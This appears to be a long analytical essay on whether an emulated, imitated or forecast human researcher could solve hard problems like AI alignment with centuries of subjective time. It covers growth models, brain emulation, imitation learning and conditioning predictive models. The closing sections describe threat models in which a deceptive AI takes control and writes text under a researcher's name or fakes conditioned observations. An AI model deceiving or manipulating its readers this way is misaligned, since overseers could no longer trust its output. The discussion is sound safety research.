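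Some problems cannot be solved by any method. The logicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote in 1928 that they expected to find a systematic procedure for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. Church and Turing each proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. A copy working on this problem would have wasted its thousand years unless it also looked for a proof of impossibility, which would have been a very good result, so whoever writes its instructions should ask for both.

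### A model of the chance of success

The researcher can put the two reasons for failure into a simple formula. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a problem like hers.

Let *q* be the chance that the problem is within her reach at all with the copy's resources. If it is, let λ be the rate at which she would solve it, so that with λ = 0.01 she has roughly a 1% chance in each year that she hasn't already succeeded. Her chance of still being stuck after *T* years on a problem within reach is then *e*^(−λ*T*), and her overall chance of success is:

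*P* = *q*(1 − *e*^(−λ*T*))

With *q* = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the last column of the table gives the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the problem is within reach if she has not solved it by then.

| Subjective time | Chance she has solved it | If not, chance it is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.06% | 50% |
| 40 years | 16% | 40% |
| 100 years | 32% | 27% |
| 300 years | 48% | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 50% | less than 0.01% |

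A forty-year career gives her about one chance in six of solving the problem. A thousand years raises that to about 50%, and more time can't raise it further because there is only a 50% chance that the problem is within her reach. Nearly all of the gain comes in the first three centuries. A copy that is still stuck in year 300 should conclude that the problem is probably beyond its reach, and the designer would do better to give it different resources than to let it keep running.

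But the result depends heavily on λ, which the researcher doesn't know. Suppose she thinks that 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 are equally likely. Her chance of success in 40 years barely changes, at about 17%. But her chance in a thousand years falls from 50% to about 34%, because even a thousand years is a short time if λ is 0.0001. For the same reason, it would be less clear that she should give up at year 300. A problem the copy hasn't solved by then may be out of reach, or may just need much more time.

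She could improve her estimate of λ by looking at her own progress. If she has proved three lemmas this year that she couldn't prove last year, the rate is probably not tiny. If she has tried the same five approaches for six years, she has reason to lower both numbers. I find it hard to see how she would estimate *q* except from similar problems that people have solved, and deciding which problems count as similar is most of the difficulty.

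### Long chains and separate attempts

The formula treats every year as a fresh attempt that gains nothing from the years before. So a thousand copies working for one year each, if their attempts are independent, have the same 50% chance as one copy working for a thousand years. This assumption is about right for a problem that someone might solve with one lucky idea, such as finding a counterexample to a conjecture.

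Many problems are more like a staircase. Suppose the solution takes ten steps in a fixed order, each of them taking ten years on average, with the length of each varying at random as before. The expected time is still a hundred years and *q* is still 0.5, but the chances are quite different:

| Subjective time | One lucky idea | Ten steps in order |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 16% | 0.4% |
| 100 years | 32% | 27% |
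| 200 years | 43% | 50% |

After 40 years the staircase looks hopeless, but after 200 it will almost certainly have worked if the problem is within reach. A long-lived copy would be most useful for this sort of problem, because failure over a human career is very weak evidence of failure over several centuries.

A thousand copies that each spent a year on the ten steps, without talking to one another, would have almost no chance of finishing them. They would do much better if they shared results, but only when several copies can work on the same step at once. If a step requires one person to spend ten years learning to see the whole subject differently, the other 999 copies can't do that for her.

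Most real projects combine work that has to happen in order with work that can be divided among copies. If a tenth of the work has to happen in order and the rest divides perfectly, adding copies can make the project at most ten times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If the researcher's problem needs a thousand years of work, and a hundred of those have to happen in order, one copy running at ten thousand times normal speed would take about 37 days. A thousand copies at that speed would take just under four days, and a million would take only slightly less.

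One way to guess how well a problem divides is to imagine two people working on it separately for a year and then meeting. It divides well if they could simply combine their reports, and badly if one person's findings would force the other to discard most of the year's work. Much of alignment research seems to me to divide badly, especially the search for the right definitions, because changing a definition in year 2 undoes work that relied on the old one. A long chain of reasoning can be split into short sessions only if written notes can preserve what each session needs to continue from the last.

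### What people gain from extra hours

Researchers have measured what people do with more time, though only on a small scale. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) gave human experts and AI agents seven open-ended tasks in machine learning research, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They made some measurable progress in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

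With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. AI agents have improved a great deal since 2024, so the comparison is out of date, but how much the experts gained from more time is still interesting. They seem to have needed a couple of hours to understand a task before they could do much with it, and someone who judged them after two hours would have badly underestimated them.

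The 32-hour figure, however, comes from taking the best result out of several eight-hour attempts; no expert worked on a task for 32 hours. It therefore measures what a designer gains by running more copies, not what a single person would gain by continuing from hour 8 to hour 32.

Chess is a cleaner test of time alone, because all the information is on the board. Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, used a chess program to check grandmasters' games and found more mistakes, and worse ones, in rapid games than in games at normal tournament speed. So time helps even people who recognise good moves almost instantly. Chess programs also play better with more time, but each doubling tends to improve their play less than the last.

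There is also evidence that time away from a problem helps. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, combined 117 studies in which people put a problem aside and came back to it. People generally did better after a break. The benefit was larger if they had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and smaller if they did something demanding during the break. Breaks helped more with tasks that required many different ideas than with puzzles that had one hidden trick. This is a reason to let the copy take walks and have weekends. But the breaks in these studies were often only minutes long, so they don't show what would happen if the copy put a problem aside for thirty years.

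### When language models think for longer

A researcher can run the same language model on the same problem hundreds of times, which would be tedious or impossible with a person. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the length of the chain roughly corresponds to thinking time.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) studied one such model, DeepSeek-R1, on 30 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The researchers had the model attempt each problem 50 times, sorted each problem's attempts into five groups by length, and compared the groups' accuracy. On many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. Average accuracy across all 30 problems followed the same pattern.

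They also asked the model to multiply numbers. However long it reasoned, it always succeeded when the numbers had up to six digits and almost always failed when they had more than twelve. In between, accuracy again rose as the reasoning got longer and then fell. The model didn't need extra time for the small numbers and couldn't use it for the large ones, even though the school method is simple and the model could write down as much as it liked within its limit.

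*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* suggests two ways in which a long attempt can fail. Sometimes the model pursues a wrong approach until it gives up. At other times it finds the right answer and then rejects it. One problem asked how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. The model correctly got 720 early on, then tried another approach and got 240. It kept returning to that second approach, and by its twentieth round of reconsidering it had also got 480. A person alone with a problem for centuries could make the same mistakes, and would have many more chances to make them.

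The researchers didn't fix how long the model thought, and an attempt that has gone wrong tends to go on for longer, so this result doesn't show that long thinking makes answers worse. The researchers say their results are no argument against giving models more time on problems that need it. A better test is to control the length, which they did on school-level word problems by cutting the model off at various points and making it answer. It lost little accuracy with about half of its usual reasoning. But those problems are easy, so this shows only that the model reasoned more than it needed to on them.

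In the same study, the researchers also tested the model's memory by asking it to choose a historical fact, solve ten competition problems, and then repeat the fact. In 30% of the 50 trials, it never stated a fact in the first place. In the rest, it remembered correctly nearly 85% of the time, and some of its failures were gibberish. Everything it had written was still available to it, so keeping records is not enough for a long run, because the copy also has to find the right record and read it correctly.

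Thinking time can matter for exploration as well as calculation. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a task in which the player combines elements to discover new ones. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance and repeated combinations less often than ordinary language models did. It did worse than o1, another reasoning model, and was more inclined than humans or o1 to keep trying new combinations that failed. These results fit the idea that longer reasoning helps with exploration, but the models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time.

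DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025 and newer models are much better at mathematics, so the exact number of digits at which its multiplication fails matters little now. The general pattern, that extra time can help with moderately hard problems but not with those that are too easy or too hard, is more likely to last.

### From hours to centuries

All of this evidence covers hours at most. To get from the 32 hours of *RE-Bench* to the copy's two million working hours, the designer has to extrapolate over sixteen doublings of time from an experiment that covers four. Curves that fit those four doublings equally well could differ widely over the next sixteen.

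Human careers are a better starting point. The copy's thousand years is fewer than five doublings of a career. People can keep making progress on one subject for decades, and some do their best work late. Many others stop having new ideas, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to ageing, administrative duties or satisfaction with past work. A simulation might remove all of these causes or none of them. Vinge guessed that a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. He gave no evidence for that figure, and nobody has evidence for three hundred years or thirty thousand either.

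The researcher could learn more by testing the copy itself. She could pick a problem that took other people about thirty years to solve, in a field she has never studied, and remove the solution from the simulated library. At ten thousand times normal speed, a thirty-year trial takes about 26 hours. She would learn something about λ from the result, but much less about *q*, because every problem with a known solution is one that some human was able to solve. Still, if the copy needed three hundred years, she would know to expect much less from the remaining centuries.

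## Copying the person: brain emulation and trained imitation

The researcher needs a copy of herself for the thirty-year trial, and what the copy preserves depends on how it is made. A brain emulation should preserve whatever her brain does, including things she has never had occasion to do. A trained imitation preserves the behavior that appears in the record of her, using whatever mechanism training produces. The two might be indistinguishable over an afternoon, but how they perform over a thousand years depends heavily on whether each can learn.

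### Scanning, reconstructing and running a brain

The designer of an emulation has to choose how much biophysical detail to match, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. The designer might treat each neuron as a simple device that fires when its input passes a threshold, or simulate the flow of ions through every branch of the cell. Nobody knows how much detail is needed to preserve the way a person thinks.

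Anatomists map a brain's wiring by preserving the brain, cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing them with electron microscopes. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them. Present methods only work on a dead brain, so the employer could not get the copy while the researcher was alive.

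A connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but not exactly how strongly one affects another. Modellers therefore also want recordings of activity in a living brain, ideally the same brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a dataset that combines whole-brain activity and wiring from a single zebrafish larva. With both kinds of data, modellers can give every neuron a set of equations, adjust the equations until the simulated activity resembles the recordings, and run the resulting simulation.

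Checking a brain map for errors could cost far more than imaging the brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, for mapping a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, while human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. At the same price per neuron, proofreading its map would cost between about $9 trillion and $26 trillion, so human emulation is infeasible unless software does nearly all of the proofreading.

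### What the copy needs in order to keep learning

A brain changes on at least two timescales. Let *x* be the activity of its neurons at a given moment, *w* the strengths of their connections, *u* the input from the senses, and *m* the chemical signals, such as dopamine, that influence when connections change. In a very simplified form:

rate of change of *x* = *F*(*x*, *w*, *u*)

rate of change of *w* = *G*(*x*, *w*, *m*)

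*F* describes thinking from one moment to the next, and *G* describes learning. Real learning also involves growing new synapses, switching genes on and off, and sleep. An emulation with the right *w* and *F* but no *G* would have the researcher's memories and could probably finish an argument she had half worked out, but it would remember nothing about the argument the next day. Similarly, people with severe anterograde amnesia keep most of their old memories but form almost no lasting new ones of what happens to them.

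A version of *G* that is slightly wrong might be more dangerous, because a short test wouldn't reveal the error. Suppose every connection in the emulation loses an extra 0.1% of its strength per day, and nothing makes up for the loss. Nobody would notice after a day, but the connections would have lost about 31% of their strength after a year and 97% after ten years.

At best, a scan of a dead brain can show *w* at one moment. To find *G*, neuroscientists have to watch living brains change. That includes tracking chemical signals, which are even harder to record across a whole brain than the firing of neurons. They might not need to measure all of this in the researcher herself, since much of *G* is presumably common to everyone. But people also differ in how they learn, and her employer presumably chose her partly because she learns well.

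### How far emulation has got

The neuron counts in this table come from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Scanned, with a fully proofread map on the way |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete, for a female and a male |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Parts of the brain |
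| Human | about 86 billion | Small samples |

The fruit fly has the largest brain that anyone has fully mapped. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the report, had earlier used a fly connectome to build a computer model with simplified neurons. When he and his colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that control feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions. But the model can't learn as a fly does because its connection strengths are fixed, so it reproduces only some of a fly's reflexes.

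Dueweke (2025) describes a larger simulation, a model of the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it in a resting state. Since nobody has mapped a mouse's entire cortex synapse by synapse, the model can't be a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. It is a cortex of roughly the right size and type, useful for studying epilepsy but far from preserving what one animal has learned.

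The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that computers can now simulate entire small nervous systems, while Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, says there is no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. Both are right, because running a model is much easier than showing that it behaves like the animal. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* suggests a good test for a simulated worm. It should respond as the real worm would when poked or exposed to light, and it should keep behaving like a worm without accumulating errors. For a copy that has to last a thousand years, the second requirement is the more important one.

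The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a shortage of data as a bigger obstacle than a shortage of computers or algorithms. It considers faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. But a human brain has several hundred thousand times as many neurons as a fly's, and Google Research calls modelling a human brain "out of reach". The researcher can't expect an emulation within six weeks, or within any period her employer is likely to accept.

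### Training a model on what she did

A trained imitation needs no scan. Engineers could collect the researcher's emails, drafts, code and recorded conversations, and train a neural network to predict what she did at each point. If *h*ₜ is everything that had happened up to step *t* and *a*ₜ is what she did next, training adjusts the network to make this number small:

average of −log *p*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

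The network's score improves whenever it gives a higher probability to what she actually did, however it arrives at that probability. Suppose she rejected proofs because of gaps in their reasoning, and the ones she rejected happened to be the ones longer than ten pages. The network may learn to predict rejection from the page count. That rule fits her record, but it will give the wrong prediction for the first long proof that is correct.

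The record also leaves out most of her thinking. A notebook might contain a failed approach on Monday and a good one on Thursday, with nothing about what happened in between. The network can learn that good approaches tend to follow failed ones, but it has to form its own method of getting from one to the other.

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues made the best-known attempt to copy individuals with language models, without training a model on each person. They had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart. On a long-running survey of American social attitudes, the models matched about 69% of people's answers, while people matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The models were therefore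 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. They were less accurate at predicting behaviour in economic games.

That is impressive for two hours of conversation, and would be good enough for some kinds of opinion research. But the survey measures views that people already hold. Nobody had the models work on a problem for a month and compared their results with the participants'.

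Centaur, a language model trained on human decisions, imitates people in general. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's training data covered more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Its developers claimed that it predicted choices with up to 64% accuracy, and it also did well on unfamiliar scenarios and on people whose data they had held back from training.

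Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested Centaur in a way that resembles the page-count example. They changed the questions to include the instruction "Please choose option A". A model that understood the instruction would have picked A every time. Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been correct in the original experiments, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the training data and made little use of the questions' meaning. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that this shifts the burden of proof but doesn't refute the general approach. Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and didn't address Centaur's success with unfamiliar people.

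### Predicting one choice and producing a thousand

Suppose the researcher plays a game with two slot machines, and which machine is better changes halfway through. She picks the left one 53 times, realises that it has stopped paying, and picks the right one for the remaining 47 turns. The rule "she'll do what she did last time" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. If the same rule starts on the left and plays by itself, it picks the left machine all hundred times, because it doesn't take payouts into account. It predicted her choices well only because she was watching the payouts and each prediction was based on her actual previous choice.

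Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a similar rule to explain why they tested Centaur in two ways. In one test, the model predicts a person's next choice given that person's choices so far. In the other, the model makes the choices itself, given only its own earlier choices and their results.

The first task was a slot-machine game in which one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the rates swapping after 50 turns. Centaur predicted the choices of a simple learning model playing this game better than Llama, the language model Centaur was built on. But when Centaur played the game itself, it adapted to the swap less than Llama did, and in some runs it never adapted. The second task used data from people, who explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well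 as a specialised model did, but its own play didn't show the same pattern.

The third was a card-sorting task that Centaur hadn't trained on, in which players must work out an unstated rule that later changes without warning. It did worse there than a specialised model on both kinds of test. It kept to old rules after they had changed and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do.

An imitation's small errors can compound over a long run. Suppose that at each step it has a chance *ε* of doing something the researcher wouldn't do, and that this puts it in a situation unlike anything in her record, from which it never recovers. The chance that it has gone wrong by step *t* is about *εt*, as long as that is small. Summing over *T* steps gives about *εT*²/2 expected wrong steps. If *ε* is one in 10,000 and *T* is 1,000, that is about 50 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if every mistake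 stayed isolated. A prediction test would measure only the one-in-10,000 error rate, because it returns the imitation to her real history after every step.

The researcher also makes mistakes, but she usually notices when something isn't working. Engineers could help an imitation learn to do the same by recording many times when she caught her own errors. If it learned to recover, it could make many small mistakes without failing.

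Predicting a person perfectly is harder than behaving like them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compares a system that predicts people to an alien actress, who has to be cleverer than the person she plays. Someone with a working model of the researcher can run it once to get something she might do, but they might have to run it thousands of times to find out how probable that action was. A model that predicts imperfectly, however, can get a good score by using shortcuts, and engineers see only the score.

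### Wyeth's plan for uploading by steps

Cole Wyeth's 2025 proposals try to use imitation to get something close to an emulation. *Alignment proposal* (Wyeth and Demski, 2025) starts with a person who takes advice from a slightly smarter advisor under strict rules meant to keep bad advice from doing harm. Engineers record what the pair does and train a successor to imitate it. The successor then takes the person's place, with a smarter advisor, and the process repeats. Wyeth also considers simply running an imitation of a human researcher at ten times normal speed. He would find that very promising if the imitation stayed faithful over a long run, but he worries that it would be too slow to compete with smarter models that others build less carefully.

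Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, drops the advisor. He argues that an emulation of a well-chosen person could be almost perfectly aligned with the original, and that nobody has found another convincing way to align a smarter agent with her. If engineers can't scan her brain, they can have a program learn about it gradually from her behaviour and recordings of her brain activity, until the program amounts to an emulation.

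The brain recordings make her actions much easier to predict, perhaps too easy. If the program is given her brain activity from the instant before she speaks, it can read off a choice she has already made without learning how she makes choices. Wyeth would therefore supply recordings from further and further before each action as training goes on, so that the program has to work out more of the process. He would also train it from scratch rather than start with a large language model, which might already be much smarter than she is in some ways.

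The program has to imitate someone who is herself learning, and he says that running it safely for a long time will require a good theory of how such systems generalise, which is still missing. He also expects a one-time copy to drift from the original unless someone takes steps to prevent it.

### Can an imitation learn the way she does?

In the discussion of the first proposal, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation can copy a person as she is at one moment, but not how she works things out over weeks and months. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too.

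Byrnes answered with an example based on AlphaZero, a chess program that improves by playing against itself and adjusting its network after each batch of games. He imagined stopping it at a rating of 2500, about the level of a human grandmaster, and training a second network on the whole history of its improvement up to that point. He was confident that the second network could not, with no further training, continue the improvement to 3500, far above any human. Wyeth agreed about present methods but thought a future imitation learner could do it if it had access to the same simulated games and played about as many of them.

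Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, makes the argument more general. When people learn, the connections in their brains change, and later learning builds on those changes. After training, engineers usually freeze an imitation's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so it has to reproduce years of changes in a person's brain while its own weights stay fixed. He thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe both today and after a month of studying category theory, because its training data contains plenty of people who know category theory. But he says it can't imitate Joe's learning process well enough to carry him through years of work on a field that doesn't exist yet.

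Several people replied that a model can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes doubts that notes are enough and suggests an experiment, which nobody has run. Researchers would train a language model on text that contains no linear algebra or anything derived from it, then give it linear algebra textbooks and ask it to extend the subject. A person could do this after months of study, because she would come to understand the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail however many notes it wrote, because its weights would stay the same as it read. One of his critics thinks a future model could learn to write explanations so well suited to itself that it could build on them.

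Another commenter pointed out that, ten years earlier, the same argument would have seemed to rule out models that do eight-hour programming tasks. Byrnes replied that such tasks require hardly any learning from a system that has already read billions of lines of code. That may be right, but it makes his view hard to test with ordinary tasks, since he can attribute almost any success to the training data. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem.

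Engineers could let the weights keep changing, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for doing so may be closer than most people assume. The hard part is choosing what the changes should aim at. During training, the imitation learns to match what the researcher did. Once her record ends, it has to learn from something else, such as whether its proofs are valid. Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by maximising its score, it will quickly stop being kind to the ghosts.

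Wyeth wants to avoid this by imitating how the person learns as well as what she does. Engineers might define a large family of learning methods and use her record to find the one that changes as she does. Byrnes notes that even ambitious searches for learning methods choose among options that about 100 bits can specify, far fewer than a complete method requires. The researcher's record also contains only one lifetime of learning. Still, nothing rules the approach out in principle. Like brain emulation, it needs *G*, the rule by which she changes, which neither a scan nor a pile of emails contains in any obvious form.

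### More output without more thought

Suppose engineers build an imitation that works just like the researcher for a month but then loses what it has learned. In a thousand years it can make 12,000 one-month attempts at her problem, each starting from what she knew on the day of the last recording.

For a problem that needs one lucky idea, this is as good as a continuous run. It is much worse for the staircase problem, which has ten steps that take ten years each on average. On the same assumptions as before, each attempt has about a 0.8% chance of completing the first step within its month. The 12,000 attempts would complete the first step about a hundred times, but they would probably never complete the second and almost certainly never complete the third. A copy that learned would probably finish all ten steps in the first two centuries, if the problem was within its reach.

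The imitation would still produce a thousand years' worth of text, so a designer who measured progress by its length might not notice the problem. The equal-ability argument is nearly right about this kind of imitation. The imitation has far more time than the researcher, but the extra time helps little with any problem that requires her to become a different kind of thinker. Good notes would help to the extent that the imitation could understand them with the knowledge it started with.

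### Reasoning models are not copies of anyone

The AI systems that now reason for longest solve problems that no earlier language model could, but this doesn't settle whether a simulation of a person could do the same by thinking longer, because the systems didn't get this ability by imitating a person who thinks for a long time. They first learn to continue text from millions of people. Developers then train them by reinforcement, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the results, and training strengthens whatever kinds of reasoning led to good scores. Developers trained DeepSeek-R1, the model that sometimes found a right answer and then rejected it, largely in this way.

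So if a reasoning model improves with more time, that is evidence about reinforcement training, and the researcher might not improve in the same way. She also might not keep repeating the same ideas, even if the model does.

A designer could combine the methods by starting with an imitation of the researcher and rewarding it for solving problems. This would probably make it better at solving problems but less like her. That is worthwhile for a theorem with a formal proof, because others can check the proof. But for an alignment scheme that nobody outside the simulation can fully check, her employer would have wanted the copy largely because it judged things as she did, and every round of reward could change that judgement.

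## Forecasting the person's future work with a predictive model

The researcher's employer can't scan her brain, and an imitation trained on her emails may stop learning where her record ends. An easier approach is to predict the results of her thinking without simulating the thinking itself. Language models have learned to continue documents, so an engineer could give one the heading of an article by the researcher, dated 2050, and let it write the rest. If the model forecasts well, the article should contain roughly what she will have worked out by then.

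If engineers condition a predictive model on a researcher starting a project and ask for her report a year later, the model has to know her style and also estimate what happened to her in between. Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictive model as a set of hidden states that represent the world, plus a "camera", whatever process turns the world into the model's data. For a language model, the camera is the process of collecting text from the internet. Evidence about a later time also changes the model's estimate of earlier times. If we knew that someone would dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that it is in the ground today. Most of the problems with this approach come from that kind of backward inference.

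### Two thousand years of patient research

Jermyn's prompt for "Patient Research", in *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), describes an alternative history. In 2000, humanity bans research that makes machine learning more capable, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and starts spending 2% of GDP on alignment. This continues until the year 4000, when researchers publish a textbook with proofs that its methods work. Other people spend a century checking the proofs by machine and reading the book independently. The prompt ends where the textbook begins, so the model has to write the contents.

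The plan assumes a model that can forecast thousands of years ahead and stays accurate whatever engineers condition it on. Jermyn imagined a model with detailed knowledge of how people think and basic knowledge of the physical world. It wouldn't need to simulate individual cells. In case 2,000 years was too short, he would sample several textbooks from histories with different lengths and budgets, compare them, and run their proofs through checkers built in our own world.

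One commenter asked why anyone needed the elaborate scenario when they could ask the model directly. The reply was that the model only predicts the next observation, so a question won't necessarily get a true answer. For example, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution, which is a fair forecast of what such an article would contain. When they presented the title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that a full solution had been found, but they couldn't tell whether the text was its best attempt at one.

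A prompt is also limited to what someone could observe. Engineers can condition the model on newspapers reporting that a laboratory has solved alignment, but not on the laboratory having solved it. Newspapers would carry the same reports if the laboratory had made a mistake or an AI had deceived it.

### Asking for five years

Jermyn soon dropped the assumption of a perfect model. In his restricted version, the model can forecast futures that follow from its training data, but nobody can rely on it for altered pasts. If engineers gave it the condition that the industrial revolution never happened, it might still predict aeroplanes because its training data is full of them. Every condition therefore has to concern a date after the data ends, which rules out a ban in 2000.

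The simplest request is for the contents of an alignment forum five years ahead, which requires no unusual condition. Engineers could get more out of those years by conditioning on researchers spending more time on the questions that seem most important. They could also request a post in which a researcher explains what she wishes people had worked on. Jermyn's example was a post by Christiano dated 2027. Readers might disagree with such a post and still learn where several approaches lead without spending five years on them.

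Engineers can run many of these requests in parallel, but that won't help with a staircase problem, where each step depends on the one before. Jermyn rejected the idea of conditioning the model on the five years of research existing today and asking for the next five, because the most likely explanation for five years of research appearing overnight is a powerful AI. The model would then predict what that AI would write next.

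He preferred to make AI arrive later in the forecast world. Engineers could condition on the United States banning the export of designs for AI chips. Such a ban is plausible given the country's history of protectionism, and it would delay production for a few years while manufacturers built new factories. During those years, further conditions could steer society away from wanting advanced AI, for example through a religion that teaches that only human work has dignity. The engineers would ask for thousands of years of research only after that. The order matters because a sudden, large change in human values could suggest that a hidden AI was manipulating people.

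### An article from 2050 may have another author

The best-known objection to this approach comes from johnswentworth. To write a useful article from 2050, the model has to produce ideas that aren't in its training data. If it can do that, it can probably also forecast what else will exist in 2050. But if it predicts that AI systems will have taken control by then, the most probable text under the researcher's name may be text that such an AI wrote to influence its readers. So the model has to extrapolate far enough to produce useful ideas, but not so far that it predicts text written by such an AI. Nobody knows whether a range that meets both conditions exists, or how wide it would be.

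A model that predicts what a malign superintelligence would write can be dangerous without being superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as they can to say what a malign superintelligence would say. Following that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though they are only human. Asking for excellent work makes the problem worse, because exceptional quality can be evidence that an AI did the work. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by two people in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. As AI improves, exceptionally good research will also come to suggest an AI author.

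The date matters because the chance that a deceptive AI has taken control grows each year. Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a 3% chance each year to this happening if it hasn't already. The chance that it has happened within *T* years is then 1 − 0.97^*T*.

| Length of forecast | Chance that a deceptive AI has taken control |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% |
| 5 years | 14% |
| 20 years | 46% |
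| 50 years | 78% |
| 1,000 years | Almost certain |

These figures somewhat overstate the danger of reading the article, because an AI in control of the world might not write under the researcher's name. The 3% is also the model's own estimate, and the engineers may not know it.

A condition that cut the yearly chance to 0.3% would make a 50-year forecast about as risky as a 5-year one was before. To keep the same 14% risk over a thousand years, the engineers would have to cut the yearly chance to about 0.015%. A ban as strict as the one in "Patient Research" might do that, if the model assigned it a high enough probability.

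Alternatively, the engineers could run ten separate five-year forecasts. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is affected is 78%, the same as the chance that a single 50-year forecast is affected, but on average between eight and nine of the ten would be unaffected. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the risks may not be independent. If the model already assigns a probability near zero or one to such an AI coming, and only the engineers are unsure, all ten forecasts are affected or none are. Extra runs would then add no risk, but the engineers couldn't detect a bad forecast by comparing the results.

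### Evidence and intervention

A brain emulation in a sealed office doesn't have this problem, because the designer chooses what is in the office and can keep out any AI from 2050. johnswentworth's main point is that a prompt can't provide this control. It only supplies evidence about a world, rather than intervening in that world as the office's designer does.

Statisticians have a notation for the difference. Let *A* mean that no AI takes control before 2050. A simulation in a controlled environment samples the researcher's work from

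*P*(work | do(*A*))

where "do" means that someone sets *A* by hand and leaves alone everything that doesn't depend on it. A prompt can describe only observations *O*, such as thirty years of newspapers that report no trouble from AI, so it samples from

*P*(work | *O*)

The model then has to infer the most likely explanation of *O*. Governments may have regulated AI well, or an AI may have taken control in 2031 and now writes the newspapers. A real intervention would set *O* directly, so the model would not need to explain it.

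When johnswentworth wrote his objection in 2022, other researchers had begun to get counterfactual answers from language models by changing the models' internals instead of their prompts. He doubted that the technique was ready for anything as complicated as a world where AI never takes over and researchers solve alignment. But he thought better tools for understanding models' internals would help, and that people should aim to use the technique if they had those tools in time.

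### Counting improbability in bits

Even a successful intervention might produce the wrong world. johnswentworth explains why by counting the bits needed to select an outcome, which is log₂(1/*p*) for an outcome with probability *p*. If the model assigns a 1-in-32 chance to humanity surviving advanced AI, selecting the futures in which people survive takes log₂(32) = 5 bits. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about 20 bits.

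If the chance that AI doesn't take over is one in a million, every ordinary route to survival has almost no chance. The remaining futures are mostly strange ones in which a nuclear war or an asteroid ends AI development, or aliens stop it. In hardly any of them does the researcher work quietly for decades, so it isn't enough to specify "AI doesn't take over" and have the model predict the rest. The engineers would have to describe her world in detail.

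johnswentworth concludes that forecasting or imitating people can buy only a limited number of bits, so it helps most when humanity is already fairly close to safety. He still called it the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". If someone had a sufficiently capable model and no way to delay its release, he thought they should certainly ask it for future alignment research. They should start with dates not far ahead and read each answer before going further, in case it contained a warning.

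A commenter replied that an improbable world needn't demand much from the model. Suppose the prompt says which of the next 20 days are wet and which are dry, and each is equally likely. Any particular pattern has a probability of about one in a million, which is 20 bits, yet every such pattern describes an ordinary three weeks. (Another commenter would avoid distant dates by having the researcher repeat the same day with her notes, an idea that belongs with short sessions.)

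Bayes' rule shows when each of them is right. Let *m* be the probability, by the model's estimate, that a deceptive superintelligence already exists. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it could fake any observation the engineers condition on. If the observation would have probability *o* in a world without such an AI, then after conditioning:

*P*(AI exists | observation) = *m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*o*)

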